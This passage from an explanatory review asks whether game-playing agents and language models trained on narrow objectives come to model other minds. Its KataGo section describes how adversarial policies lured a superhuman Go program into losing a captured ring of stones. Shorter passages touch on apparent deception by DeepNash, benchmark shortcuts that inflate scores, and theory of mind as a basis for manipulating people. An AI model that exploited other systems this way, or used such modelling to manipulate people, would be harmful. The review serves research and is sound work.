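The successful agent had a fairly easy geometry problem. The dominant saw everything in front of it, no walls blocked its view, and the agent's input included the dominant's position and heading whenever the dominant was in sight. The agent had to learn which squares count as "in front", and a large reward or penalty depended on exactly that. Penn and Povinelli's behaviour reader would pass this test. Because children and chimpanzees solve such tasks without training on them, Labash and colleagues claim only "level 0" perspective taking for their agents,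 by which they mean the right behaviour after extensive practice on a single task.

*Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Neubig and Bisk, 2022) introduces SymmToM, a game in which agents benefit from tracking what others know. Three or four agents each start with some pieces of information. They earn reward for hearing a new piece and for telling another agent something it didn't know, with a bonus for collecting the full set and returning to base. They can see the whole grid but hear only their immediate neighbours, so an agent may see two others meet and have to guess what they told each other.

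Agents that received everyone's true knowledge as an input earned 127% more reward, on average, than agents with neither that input nor a memory. Having some form of memory increased reward by about 60%. Among the agents with memory, the best version with a hand-designed record of who knows what earned 42% more than one with an ordinary recurrent network. The ordinary network could in principle have learned to keep such a record, and would have earned more reward by doing so, but it did not learn this during training.

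Sclar and colleagues also ran tests modelled on the Sally-Anne task. The agents generally failed to infer what two others had told each other out of earshot, and generally failed a test that required only remembering what they themselves had heard. But they passed a test of beliefs about beliefs about 75% of the time, perhaps because it involved a moving agent whose behaviour gave them feedback. This order of difficulty suggests that the tests measured memory and navigation as well as theory of mind. In the larger games, even the agents with perfect knowledge of the others did worse than a simple hand-written routine, so the training method had other problems.

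The card game Yōkai allows a sharper test. Players work together to group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player privately looks at two cards and moves one card. Players can also leave hints. If a player knows that one card is blue, looks at a second card and puts the two together, a partner can infer that the second card is probably blue too. Ending the game early brings a higher score, but players then have to rely on such inferences instead of checking every card.

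In *The Yōkai Learning Environment*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and Bulling (2025) trained agents for a billion steps on a nine-card version of the game, adding small rewards for useful moves. Five people who played 25 games won 95% of them and successfully ended 65% early. The best agent won 72% and never successfully ended a game early, although its input listed every card it had seen. The best agent that had to rely on its own memory won 44%, or 48% when the researchers also trained it to predict card colours.

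Success rates fell by 88.5% on average when the agents were paired with separately trained partners. The rate for the agent with the memory aid fell from about 72% to 9%. Ruhdorfer and colleagues then retrained that agent with a form of Other-Play that blocks conventions about colour and position. Its success rate with separately trained partners rose to 27%, but its success rate with copies of itself dropped to 33%. Much of its earlier skill had apparently consisted of private conventions.

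The researchers put the retrained agents in a position where the partner's last move revealed the colour of an unseen card, which made one move clearly the best. The agent with the memory aid ranked this move about 87th among its options on average, and the agent trained to predict colours ranked it about 99th. Both ranked plainly wrong moves, which put different colours together, above it, at around 30th. Forgetting may explain part of the shortfall in agents without the memory aid, since their information about the cards, as measured by probes, faded late in the game, but it can't explain why the agent with the aid also failed. This is good evidence that these agents had not reached level 3, even though reaching it would have helped them in this game.

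### When the information is worth having

An agent may also ignore its opponent because knowing more would earn it little. In the May 2027 conference paper *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp measured how much a model of the opponent is worth when two agents compete to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. Each piece was worth one point, and an agent could see only two squares around it in thick fog or five in thin fog. One learner had a separate module that predicted which food the opponent was heading for. This module was an opponent model by design, since it learned from where opponents had actually gone.

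On a map with scattered food, in the settings where ordinary training also went well, the learner with the module collected more food than the learner without it:

| Opponent | Extra food, thick fog | Extra food, thin fog |
|---|---|---|
| Food-seeker from training | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Food-seeker new to the learner | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Tracker that tries to deny the learner food | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The module's advantage against the tracker was smaller than the variation between training runs. Petran and Edelkamp attribute the lack of a clear advantage to how little there was to infer about this opponent. The learner can't see a food-seeker's target, but the tracker's target is the learner itself, which already has access to its own plans. On another map, where the food lay close together, the module added little once ordinary training had succeeded, because a learner that lost one piece of food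 could quickly reach another.

The researchers then replaced the module's predictions with zeros after training. Against the familiar opponent, the learner's average fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23 in thick fog, and from 3.50 to 3.02 in thin fog. The learner therefore used the predictions, and relied on them more in thick fog. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input of zeros, and each setting had only three training runs. The module also received past observations that the other learner did not, so part of its benefit may come from ordinary memory. Where training was unstable, the module helped the learner train reliably, and much of that advantage remained after the researchers removed the predictions.

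The most useful thing to predict about an opponent depends on the game. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of opponent model in four games. Predicting the opponent's next action and what it currently sees worked well in a tiny form of poker, where a hand lasts two or three steps, but poorly in a predator-and-prey game. The choice of method generally mattered more as opponents became more diverse, and every method performed worse against unfamiliar opponents.

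One component of the system learned only to predict the agent's own future rewards. A linear probe on its internal state could identify which opponent the agent was facing, more accurately than a probe on an untrained network of the same design. In poker, the probe on the untrained network recovered almost no information about the opponent, so nearly all the information in the trained component came from learning. This result bears directly on whether reward alone can teach an agent about others, although the component had a prediction task that an agent trained purely to act does not have.

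The same few conditions recur in the experiments where agents adapted. Their partners or opponents varied, and the agents had to discover from behaviour which one they were facing. The difference also had to change what the agent should do. Scarce food and thick fog made it do so in the foraging game, as did control over the partner's job in the soup kitchen. The agents needed memory in every case. These conditions are not sufficient, since agents in Yōkai and SymmToM learned to track what others know badly or not at all, even though both games reward it. None of the conditions concerns how simple the objective is. Weis and colleagues used the same payoffs for agents that learned to read their opponents and agents that only learned to defect.

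## Game-playing systems trained on winning and losing

The best-known game-playing programs mostly trained against copies of themselves and kept no memory of earlier games with the same player. Their training therefore gave them little incentive to learn about individual opponents, and their records show how well an agent can play without doing so. A few systems did learn something about people, or about particular opponents, because their developers changed the training opponents or data.

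### Go programs and an unfamiliar opponent

KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, learned by a method much like AlphaZero's. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of the chance of winning (the value). To choose a move, the program searches ahead:

1. It follows promising moves for both sides until it reaches a position that it has not yet examined.
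2. It runs the network on that position.
3. It uses the resulting value to update its estimate of every move that led there.
4. It repeats this many times and then favours the move that it has explored most.

During training, the policy learns to imitate the results of the search, and the value learns to predict who wins.

KataGo's search uses the same policy to suggest moves for both sides. This is accurate in self-play, where the opponent is a copy, but against anyone else it amounts to assuming that the opponent is another KataGo. In theory that need not matter, since idealised self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent can beat on average.

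Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo was far from such a strategy. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary's search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so the adversary had a good model of its opponent by design. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, that version lost all of its next 1,000 games.

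The researchers then trained a new adversary against the protected program. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. The adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. For most of a losing game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. Yet amateurs could beat the adversary by playing normally. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

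The ring attack is a clear case of a program trained only to win exploiting flaws in another program's reasoning. The adversary trained against a single frozen victim, as did the agent that learned extortion in the prisoner's dilemma, so it needed no general understanding of other players. KataGo's failure was mainly a misjudgment of the board rather than of its opponent. A human in the same position would see that the ring was in danger without considering what the other player was thinking. KataGo missed the danger, apparently because its own style of play had rarely produced such positions in training.

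KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with these rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the new version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- **More practice with the attack.** KataGo's May 2024 network had seen many more ring positions, but a new adversary still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary beat the December 2023 network with an unrelated trick, though this worked less well against deeper search.
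- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had met. A fresh one, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against the final version at 512 positions per move.
- **A different kind of network.** The researchers trained a Go program on a vision transformer instead of the usual convolutional network, and ring attacks beat it too.

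Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself leaves mistakes uncorrected, because an agent that only plays an opponent with its own strength and reasoning may never explore the positions that would expose them. Training against one attacker protected KataGo from that attacker but not from variations that people handle just as easily.

### Chess engines that give a head start

Preparing for human mistakes can change how a program plays odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without a piece, such as a knight or the queen. A normal engine plans for the best possible replies, so without its queen it rates nearly every move as losing and has little reason to prefer positions where a person is likely to make a mistake.

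Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that learned by self-play. For games in which it starts without some of its pieces, its developers first used a setting called contempt, which makes the engine assume a weaker opponent. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the quality of play fell quickly as more pieces were removed. Without a bishop, the network seemed to evaluate some positions as if the bishop were still there. A project member recalls in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that volunteers then trained networks for specific odds, and that these were much stronger.

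A commenter on *some data from leelapieceodds*, who was unsure of the details, says these networks were trained against Maia, a program that imitates human players. The search reportedly does not use Maia to predict the opponent's replies. If so, whatever the bots have learned about people is part of how they evaluate positions and moves, and they have no separate model of a person.

Lichess, the website where the bots play, notes that they avoid exchanging pieces even when this objectively worsens their position. A stronger engine would exploit such moves, but they often work against people. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), a player would need a rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to score evenly in slow games against a bot that starts without a knight.

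This is still level 0 on the five-level scale, because it requires only a fixed reaction to how people typically play. It is nonetheless knowledge of human weaknesses, and it came from changing the training opponent without changing the aim of the game.

### Why an equilibrium strategy bluffs

Poker adds hidden cards, and good players bluff. A simplified game shows why bluffing does not require knowledge of the opponent. Suppose the pot holds $100 and Alice is equally likely to have an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. She can check, in which case they compare hands, or bet $100, in which case Bob can call or fold.

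If Alice bets only with her good hands, Bob should fold whenever she bets. She then wins the $100 pot half the time, an average of $50. Suppose she also bets with half of her worthless hands, so that a third of her bets are bluffs. When Bob calls, he wins $200 a third of the time and loses $100 two thirds of the time:

(1/3) × 200 − (2/3) × 100 = 0

Alice bets in 75% of hands and averages $75 per hand whatever Bob does, so he has no reason to prefer calling or folding. If he always folds, she takes the $100 pot each time she bets. If he always calls, she averages 0.5 × 200 − 0.25 × 100 = $75.

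The right amount of bluffing depends only on the sizes of the bet and the pot, but knowing how Bob plays would still help Alice. If he always calls, she can stop bluffing and average $100.

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player poker, learned to balance its bets in this way through self-play, without data from human games. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much more it would have won by acting differently at each decision. It added these differences to a running total for each action and chose actions with higher totals more often. This feedback is much richer than the result of the hand alone. The main training run took eight days on one server and cost about $144.

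Before acting on its actual hand, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding. It also tracks the probability that an observer who knew its strategy would assign to each of those hands, given its past bets. This resembles the top of the scale, where an agent tracks what others believe about it. But the designers built the calculation in, and it describes an ideal observer's beliefs, not a particular opponent's.

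Pluribus played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand, with a standard error of 25. Each professional kept the same alias throughout, so the humans could study how each opponent, including Pluribus, tended to play. Pluribus had no information about its opponents' identities and did not adapt to them. The equilibrium guarantee does not extend to six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is experimental.

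*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a successor that plays much smaller poker games, does adapt to its opponent. Its network receives the record of all earlier hands against the current opponent. It trained against strong versions of itself, older versions, and hand-written programs with flaws such as betting too aggressively. In Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game, it won about 1 big blind per hand from the flawed programs, about twice as much as an agent trained only by self-play, without the record.

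The same pattern held against flawed programs that the agent had not met in training. Hiding the record from the trained agent roughly halved its winnings, which shows that it used the information. The network was not separately trained to predict opponents, so it learned about them by learning to win chips. Since the flawed programs followed fixed strategies, this is evidence for level 1.

### Stratego and what a copy would do

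In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the highest-ranked piece, the 10, if the Spy attacks first.

In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash by self-play with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. DeepNash does not search ahead or calculate which pieces the opponent probably has. It won 84% of 50 ranked games on Gravon, a website used by strong players, and reached third place in the rankings.

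Some of DeepNash's moves look like deliberate deception. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified Scout, a very weak piece, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to attack it, and the Scout captured the Spy. In another game, DeepNash advanced its real 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently taking it for a weaker piece.

Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. Such moves can arise for the same reason as in the poker calculation. If only a 10 ever chased an 8, every chase would reveal the 10. Sometimes chasing with a Scout makes the chasing piece harder to identify, and training rewards this mixture if it wins more games. DeepNash can therefore make these moves without a model of what its current opponent believes.

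DeepNash responds to what its opponent has seen. In one position it had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent but estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, because its remaining pieces were still unidentified. This is a limited form of tracking another player's knowledge. But the input already marked which of DeepNash's pieces had moved or been revealed, so the network did not have to infer what the opponent had seen.

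*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Its training cost a few thousand dollars. Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos has a dedicated network for guessing the opponent's hidden pieces, and it searches ahead from many sampled guesses. The network learned from self-play games, in which the true pieces were known.

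Its guesses therefore depend on how a copy of Ataraxos would behave. Suppose, for illustration, that an unknown piece has a 10% chance of being the Spy. Copies advance a Spy in a certain way 30% of the time and other pieces 10% of the time. After seeing such an advance, the probability that the piece is the Spy is

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 25%

If a person never advances the Spy like that, the right answer is 0%, but the network would still output 25%. Sokota and colleagues trained it in a way meant to help with unfamiliar styles of play, but it does not learn a person's habits from one game to the next. They told Niemeijer that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and they spread the 20 games over three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses, but he did not find one that he could use regularly.

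*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) reports superhuman play by a program in Fog of War chess, a variant with hidden information in which players have to consider what their opponent knows. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for Generals.io, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. This agent is a purer case of sparse reward because it trained by self-play on wins and losses alone. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

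### Diplomacy and the limits of self-play

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They give their orders simultaneously, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's unit supports it with an order that matches the attack exactly. Two allies might agree that France attacks and Germany supports, or the reverse. Either arrangement works if both follow it, so there are many equilibria. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

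*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 87% of the points against top human players over 26 games. But in the same version, a program trained specifically to exploit DORA could win about 90% of the time.

The seven-player results were very different. A player who does as well as everyone else averages one seventh of the points, or 14.3%. Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent at a table with six copies of another:

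| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, built from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DipNet, a weaker imitator of human play | 22.8% |
| SearchBot | DipNet | 49.4% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a separate training run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot did terribly at a table of DORAs, so DORA was not simply a weak player. Against DipNet, DORA scored above par but less than half as much as SearchBot did, and it also struggled with a second DORA that had learned different conventions. The researchers also trained an agent that started from networks based on human games, which averaged 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six DORAs. More of DORA's kind of self-play would not necessarily help it play with people, because nothing in that training favours human conventions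 over any others.

The next system, Diplodocus, used human games throughout training. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a network to imitate human players. The planner then chose moves that scored well but penalised moves that people would rarely make. Leaving out a term that shrinks as planning continues, the probability of a move a is

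π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is how often the imitation network would choose the move, Q(a) is its expected score, and λ sets how closely to follow human play. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, and B scores 0.1 higher. The formula gives B a probability of about 23% with λ = 0.1 and about 94% with λ = 0.02.

Diplodocus plans as if the players had a range of λ values, then uses a low λ for its own move. It therefore models the others as playing roughly like people and searches for a strong response. Two versions played in a 200-game tournament, with one program and six anonymous humans in each game. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games.

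Meta's Cicero, announced in November 2022, applied the same idea to the full game, in which players negotiate in writing. It combined planning anchored to human play with a language model trained on messages from human games. It also used the conversation so far to predict what each player would do, which gave it information about particular players' plans that Diplodocus could not get. Because its developers designed it to make these predictions and supplied the human data they required, Cicero does not show that playing to win is enough to produce a rich model of other players.

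### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of simulated agents in an arena with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders earned reward when no seeker could see them, and seekers earned it when they could see a hider. The objective was simple, but the feedback was dense because it came at every step. Six phases emerged as training went on:

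1. Seekers chased hiders, and hiders ran away.
2. Hiders used boxes to build shelters.
3. Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. Hiders put the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move.
5. Seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the shelters.
6. Hiders locked the boxes in place first.

The hiders' apparent foresight about the seekers' plans in the fourth phase could have come from reinforcement. They had already lost many games to seekers with ramps, and reward would strengthen any habit of removing ramps early. This adaptation happened over a long period of training as the typical opponent changed. None of the six strategies requires an agent to identify the opponent in front of it, so level 0 is enough. Avoiding a seeker's view requires sensitivity to lines of sight but not to beliefs, as in the grid-world version of the chimpanzee experiment.

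These agents might have represented more than they needed. To find out, researchers would have to test them with unfamiliar opponents whose habits required different responses, or with seekers that had false beliefs about where the hiders were.

### What the records can show

| System | Training signal | Trained with | Knowledge of the current opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Game result and search results | Copies of itself | Assumes a copy |
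| Pluribus | Chips won, compared with alternatives | Copies of itself | None beyond the current hand |
| AlphaExploitem | Chips won | Itself, older versions and flawed programs | Habits seen in earlier hands |
| DeepNash | Game result | Copies of itself | Visible moves and revealed pieces |
| Ataraxos | Game result, plus true pieces for the guessing network | Copies of itself | Guesses at hidden pieces, assuming a copy |
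| Diplodocus | Game score, with a pull towards human play | Itself, anchored to human games | How people generally play |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Whether hiders are visible at each step | Each other | No need to identify individuals |

A system can achieve superhuman results and make moves that look deceptive while knowing very little about any particular opponent. This is evidence against the premise that influencing others well always requires a model of them, at least in two-sided contests. It gives less support to the claim that simple objectives are safe, because an adversary trained only to win against KataGo learned to lead that far stronger player into a disastrous mistake.

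A win record is also poor evidence that a model is absent. Most of these projects aimed to build a strong player, not to compare training conditions or examine what the network represents. AlphaExploitem is more informative because its developers hid the opponent's history and measured how much performance dropped. DeepNash's bluffs are weaker evidence because Perolat and colleagues chose them to illustrate what it could do. A better test would vary the evidence available to DeepNash about the opponent's beliefs and check whether its bluffs changed in the right direction. Changing only the beliefs would not work, because DeepNash could not detect the difference.

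## Language models trained on narrow tasks

Diplodocus and Cicero needed records of human games before they could play well with people. Language models start with a much larger record of human behaviour, because in pretraining, the first stage of their training, they learn to predict the next word in a huge body of mostly human text. Any reward for solving tasks comes afterwards. By then the model already knows a good deal about people, whereas a game-playing agent that starts from random weights can learn about others only from its task. For language models, we therefore have to ask what narrow training adds to their knowledge of people, what it removes and what it uses.

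### What predicting text teaches

Suppose a story in the training text follows the Sally-Anne plot and has reached the words "Sally came back and looked in the". The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and its penalty is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that follows. If that word is "basket" and the model gave "basket" and "box" 50% each, the penalty is 1 bit. If it gave "basket" 90%, the penalty is 0.15 bits. This feedback is immediate and concerns exactly what a character falsely believes. In this respect, pretraining is closer to the training of ToMnet than to learning from delivered soups or from wins and losses.

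A novel or a forum quarrel is easier to predict for a model that keeps track of who wants what and who has heard what. But training a model to predict text also rewards learning simpler patterns. In stories where an object is moved without a character's knowledge, the character nearly always looks in the old place, so a model can learn to predict this without tracking anyone's beliefs. Researchers have a similar dispute over whether chimpanzees read minds or behaviour, but language models pose an added problem because their training text includes descriptions of the tests themselves.

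Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later. It trains the model on questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems and coding tasks. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training compares their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes eight answers, three of them right, and a right answer earns 1. Then A_i is about +1.3 for each right answer and −0.8 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so the model learns nothing from the question.

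A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. Training on verifiable rewards therefore works best on abilities the model already shows occasionally, although small gains can build on one another over a long training run. Most chat models are also trained on people's approval, which more directly encourages them to model their readers, so a finished commercial model does not show the effect of verifiable rewards alone.

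### Whether mathematics and code carry over

The classic psychological tests no longer distinguish between good models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn report in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) that GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini answered nearly every Sally-Anne question correctly. All four are reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

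The same researchers also wrote 14 new questions with small twists like those that had led GPT-3 to answer incorrectly. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and writes the label "nike shoes" himself. With its reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when asked why. Across the 14 questions, Claude averaged 71% of the available marks with its reasoning on and 50% with it off. The other three models averaged between 64% and 68%.

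Almost every model answered the same four questions wrong. In one of these, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves the house, and Lin moves the flower. Claude identified the story in its reasoning as a classic false-belief task, which borders on evaluation awareness, and answered that Adu would look on the chest. But the flower had been on top of the chest, so Adu would see at once that it was gone.

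De Haan and colleagues think that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new way of thinking about minds. They draw on earlier research that reached the same conclusion about mathematics and programming. Their explanation also fits the benchmark results they took from other researchers. Reasoning models had their clearest lead on FANToM, a benchmark that gives credit only if a model correctly answers every question of one type about a story. This scoring makes a modest gain in consistency look like a large gain in ability. For example, a hypothetical model that is right 90% of the time would get five independent questions all right 59% of the time, while one that is right 98% of the time would do so 90% of the time.

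However, Claude with reasoning and Claude without it have the same weights and training, so comparing them shows how much working through a problem helps, not the effect of reinforcement learning.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared more models on three benchmarks. HiToM nests beliefs up to four deep, ToMATO uses conversations between role-playing characters, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The figures are percentages of correct answers, first without reasoning and then with it:

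| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4, 54.9 | 78.2, 74.9 | 76.3, 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8, 48.1 | 70.5, 64.8 | 67.4, 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6, 68.0 | 73.2, 71.4 | 75.4, 77.5 |
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7, 54.7 | 82.2, 79.2 | 79.7, 80.3 |
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7, 74.7 | 82.2, 81.7 | 79.7, 81.8 |

The reasoning models did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO in every pair. The DeepSeek pair is the most informative about training, because DeepSeek built R1 from the same pretrained base as V3, using extensive reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. R1 scored about 4 points higher than V3 on ToMBench and about 3 points lower on ToMATO.

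R1's loss of 14.5 points on HiToM looks more serious, but some of it may come from the test conditions. Gong and colleagues limited answers to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) wherever they could. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut off English text, so some of them may be unfinished. When the researchers made Qwen3-8B stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and give an answer, its HiToM score rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. This gain is consistent with answers having been cut off, but also with Gong and colleagues' view that long deliberation leads models astray on hard social questions.

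On this evidence, training on mathematics and code has a small and uneven effect on how well language models answer questions about minds. It doesn't seem to erase what they learned about people in pretraining, so a developer who trains a model only on technical problems can't count on it losing that knowledge.

### Rewarding models for solving belief puzzles

Researchers have also applied verifiable rewards to questions about beliefs. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 900 questions from each of up to three benchmarks. A right answer earned 1 point, and following the required format earned 0.1.

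After training on HiToM questions with one, two or three levels of nested beliefs, the model scored 73%, 78% and 87% on those levels, and 94% on a fourth level left out of its training. Before training, when told to reason step by step, it had scored 66% on the first level and 34% on the fourth. Deeper nesting should be harder, so a model that scores higher on it is probably not working through the nested beliefs.

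In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a likely reason. To answer a HiToM question such as where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, it is enough to know where the beans were when Nathan, the outermost character, left the scene. This rule ignores what Emma and Jack saw, but it gives the right answer to 99% of questions at the third and fourth levels.

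Zhong and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in eight popular benchmarks. They asked a language model to propose simple rules, then tested the rules on questions the model had not seen. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat guessing by at least 20 percentage points. They also measured how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predicted the correct answer. Four of the benchmarks had serious shortcuts: HiToM, ExploreToM, FANToM and ToMi. These include all three of the datasets that Sarangi and Salam used for training.

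Both studies trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, so their results can stand side by side. Each pair gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training:

| Study | Trained on | Score on that benchmark | Score on a benchmark not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarangi and Salam | HiToM | 44.4, 82.9 | OpenToM: 59.2, 59.9 |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | 62.0, 94.3 | HiToM: 43.6, 35.3 |
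| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46.4, 89.1 | ToMATO: 67.5, 70.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | 46.4, 89.1 | ExploreToM: 62.0, 71.0 |

Training models on a benchmark with shortcuts greatly improved their scores on that benchmark but brought no useful gains on others. Training on OpenToM, in which Zhong and colleagues had found no shortcuts, did improve scores on other benchmarks. However, the gain on ToMATO was only about 3 points, and the larger gain was on ExploreToM, which also has shortcuts.

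Other tests by Zhong and colleagues give better evidence that the model learned something general about OpenToM's stories. After training only on questions about what one character believes, it correctly answered 74% of questions about what one character believes another believes, up from 46% before training. The researchers also changed a word or two in each story to reverse the right answer, such as by changing "like" to "dislike". The model's accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while that of a model trained to imitate correct answers fell from 83% to 66%. Written reasoning also helped, since reinforcement learning without it reached only 79% on the original stories.

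Language models often state correctly what a character believes and then mispredict what the character will do. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness by training models to write a short rule before answering. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer's latte, and a coworker swaps in almond milk while Noor is busy. A rule for this story might be that if Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk, she will use it for the latte. The reward depended on a right answer and the presence of an if-clause, but not on whether the rule was true or whether the model used it.

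Across five sizes of Qwen2.5 model and four benchmarks, average accuracy was 45.5% before training, 67.0% after reinforcement learning with free-form reasoning and 74.2% after reinforcement learning with rules. The rules were about half as long as the free-form reasoning. When the researchers added the rules from the larger models to the stories, GPT-4o-mini usually answered more accurately, so those rules contained useful information.

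However, the advantage of rules over free-form reasoning varied widely across benchmarks. It averaged 11 to 12 points on HiToM and ToMi, both of which have shortcuts, but 4 points on BigToM and 2 on OpenToM. An if-then rule may be a convenient way to express a shortcut. Oh and colleagues tested the models on new questions from the benchmarks used in training, so the scores don't show whether the skill carries over to other formats.

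### Answering questions about beliefs and acting on them

Even a benchmark without shortcuts measures only whether a model can answer questions about other people's minds. An employee might be able to explain that a colleague has not seen the new schedule, but never think to pass it on. In a 2025 position paper, Riemer and colleagues argued that theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken for large language models. They distinguished "literal" theory of mind, the ability to report what others believe, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to act well on those beliefs. An agent needs functional theory of mind to manipulate people.

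Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, built 300 tasks to measure both. A few agents, usually three, share a simulated house. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows some facts the others don't, and can send only a few messages. One agent might know which table an object belongs on while another is the only one able to put it there. After each attempt, the researchers also asked the agents what their teammates knew. They kept a task only if agents could complete it when everyone had all the information, so failures should not come mainly from trouble finding or carrying things.

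On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts. Results for single attempts show a wide gap between answering and acting:

| Model | Belief questions right, hard set | Tasks completed, hard set | Belief questions right, standard set | Tasks completed, standard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 63.3% | 6.7% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| o3 | 52.5% | 5.0% | 34.2% | 12.5% |
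| GPT-5.4 | 44.2% | 3.3% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one task, the only agent that knew the right table first wrote to a teammate it could not reach. It then sent an irrelevant fact to the teammate it could reach.

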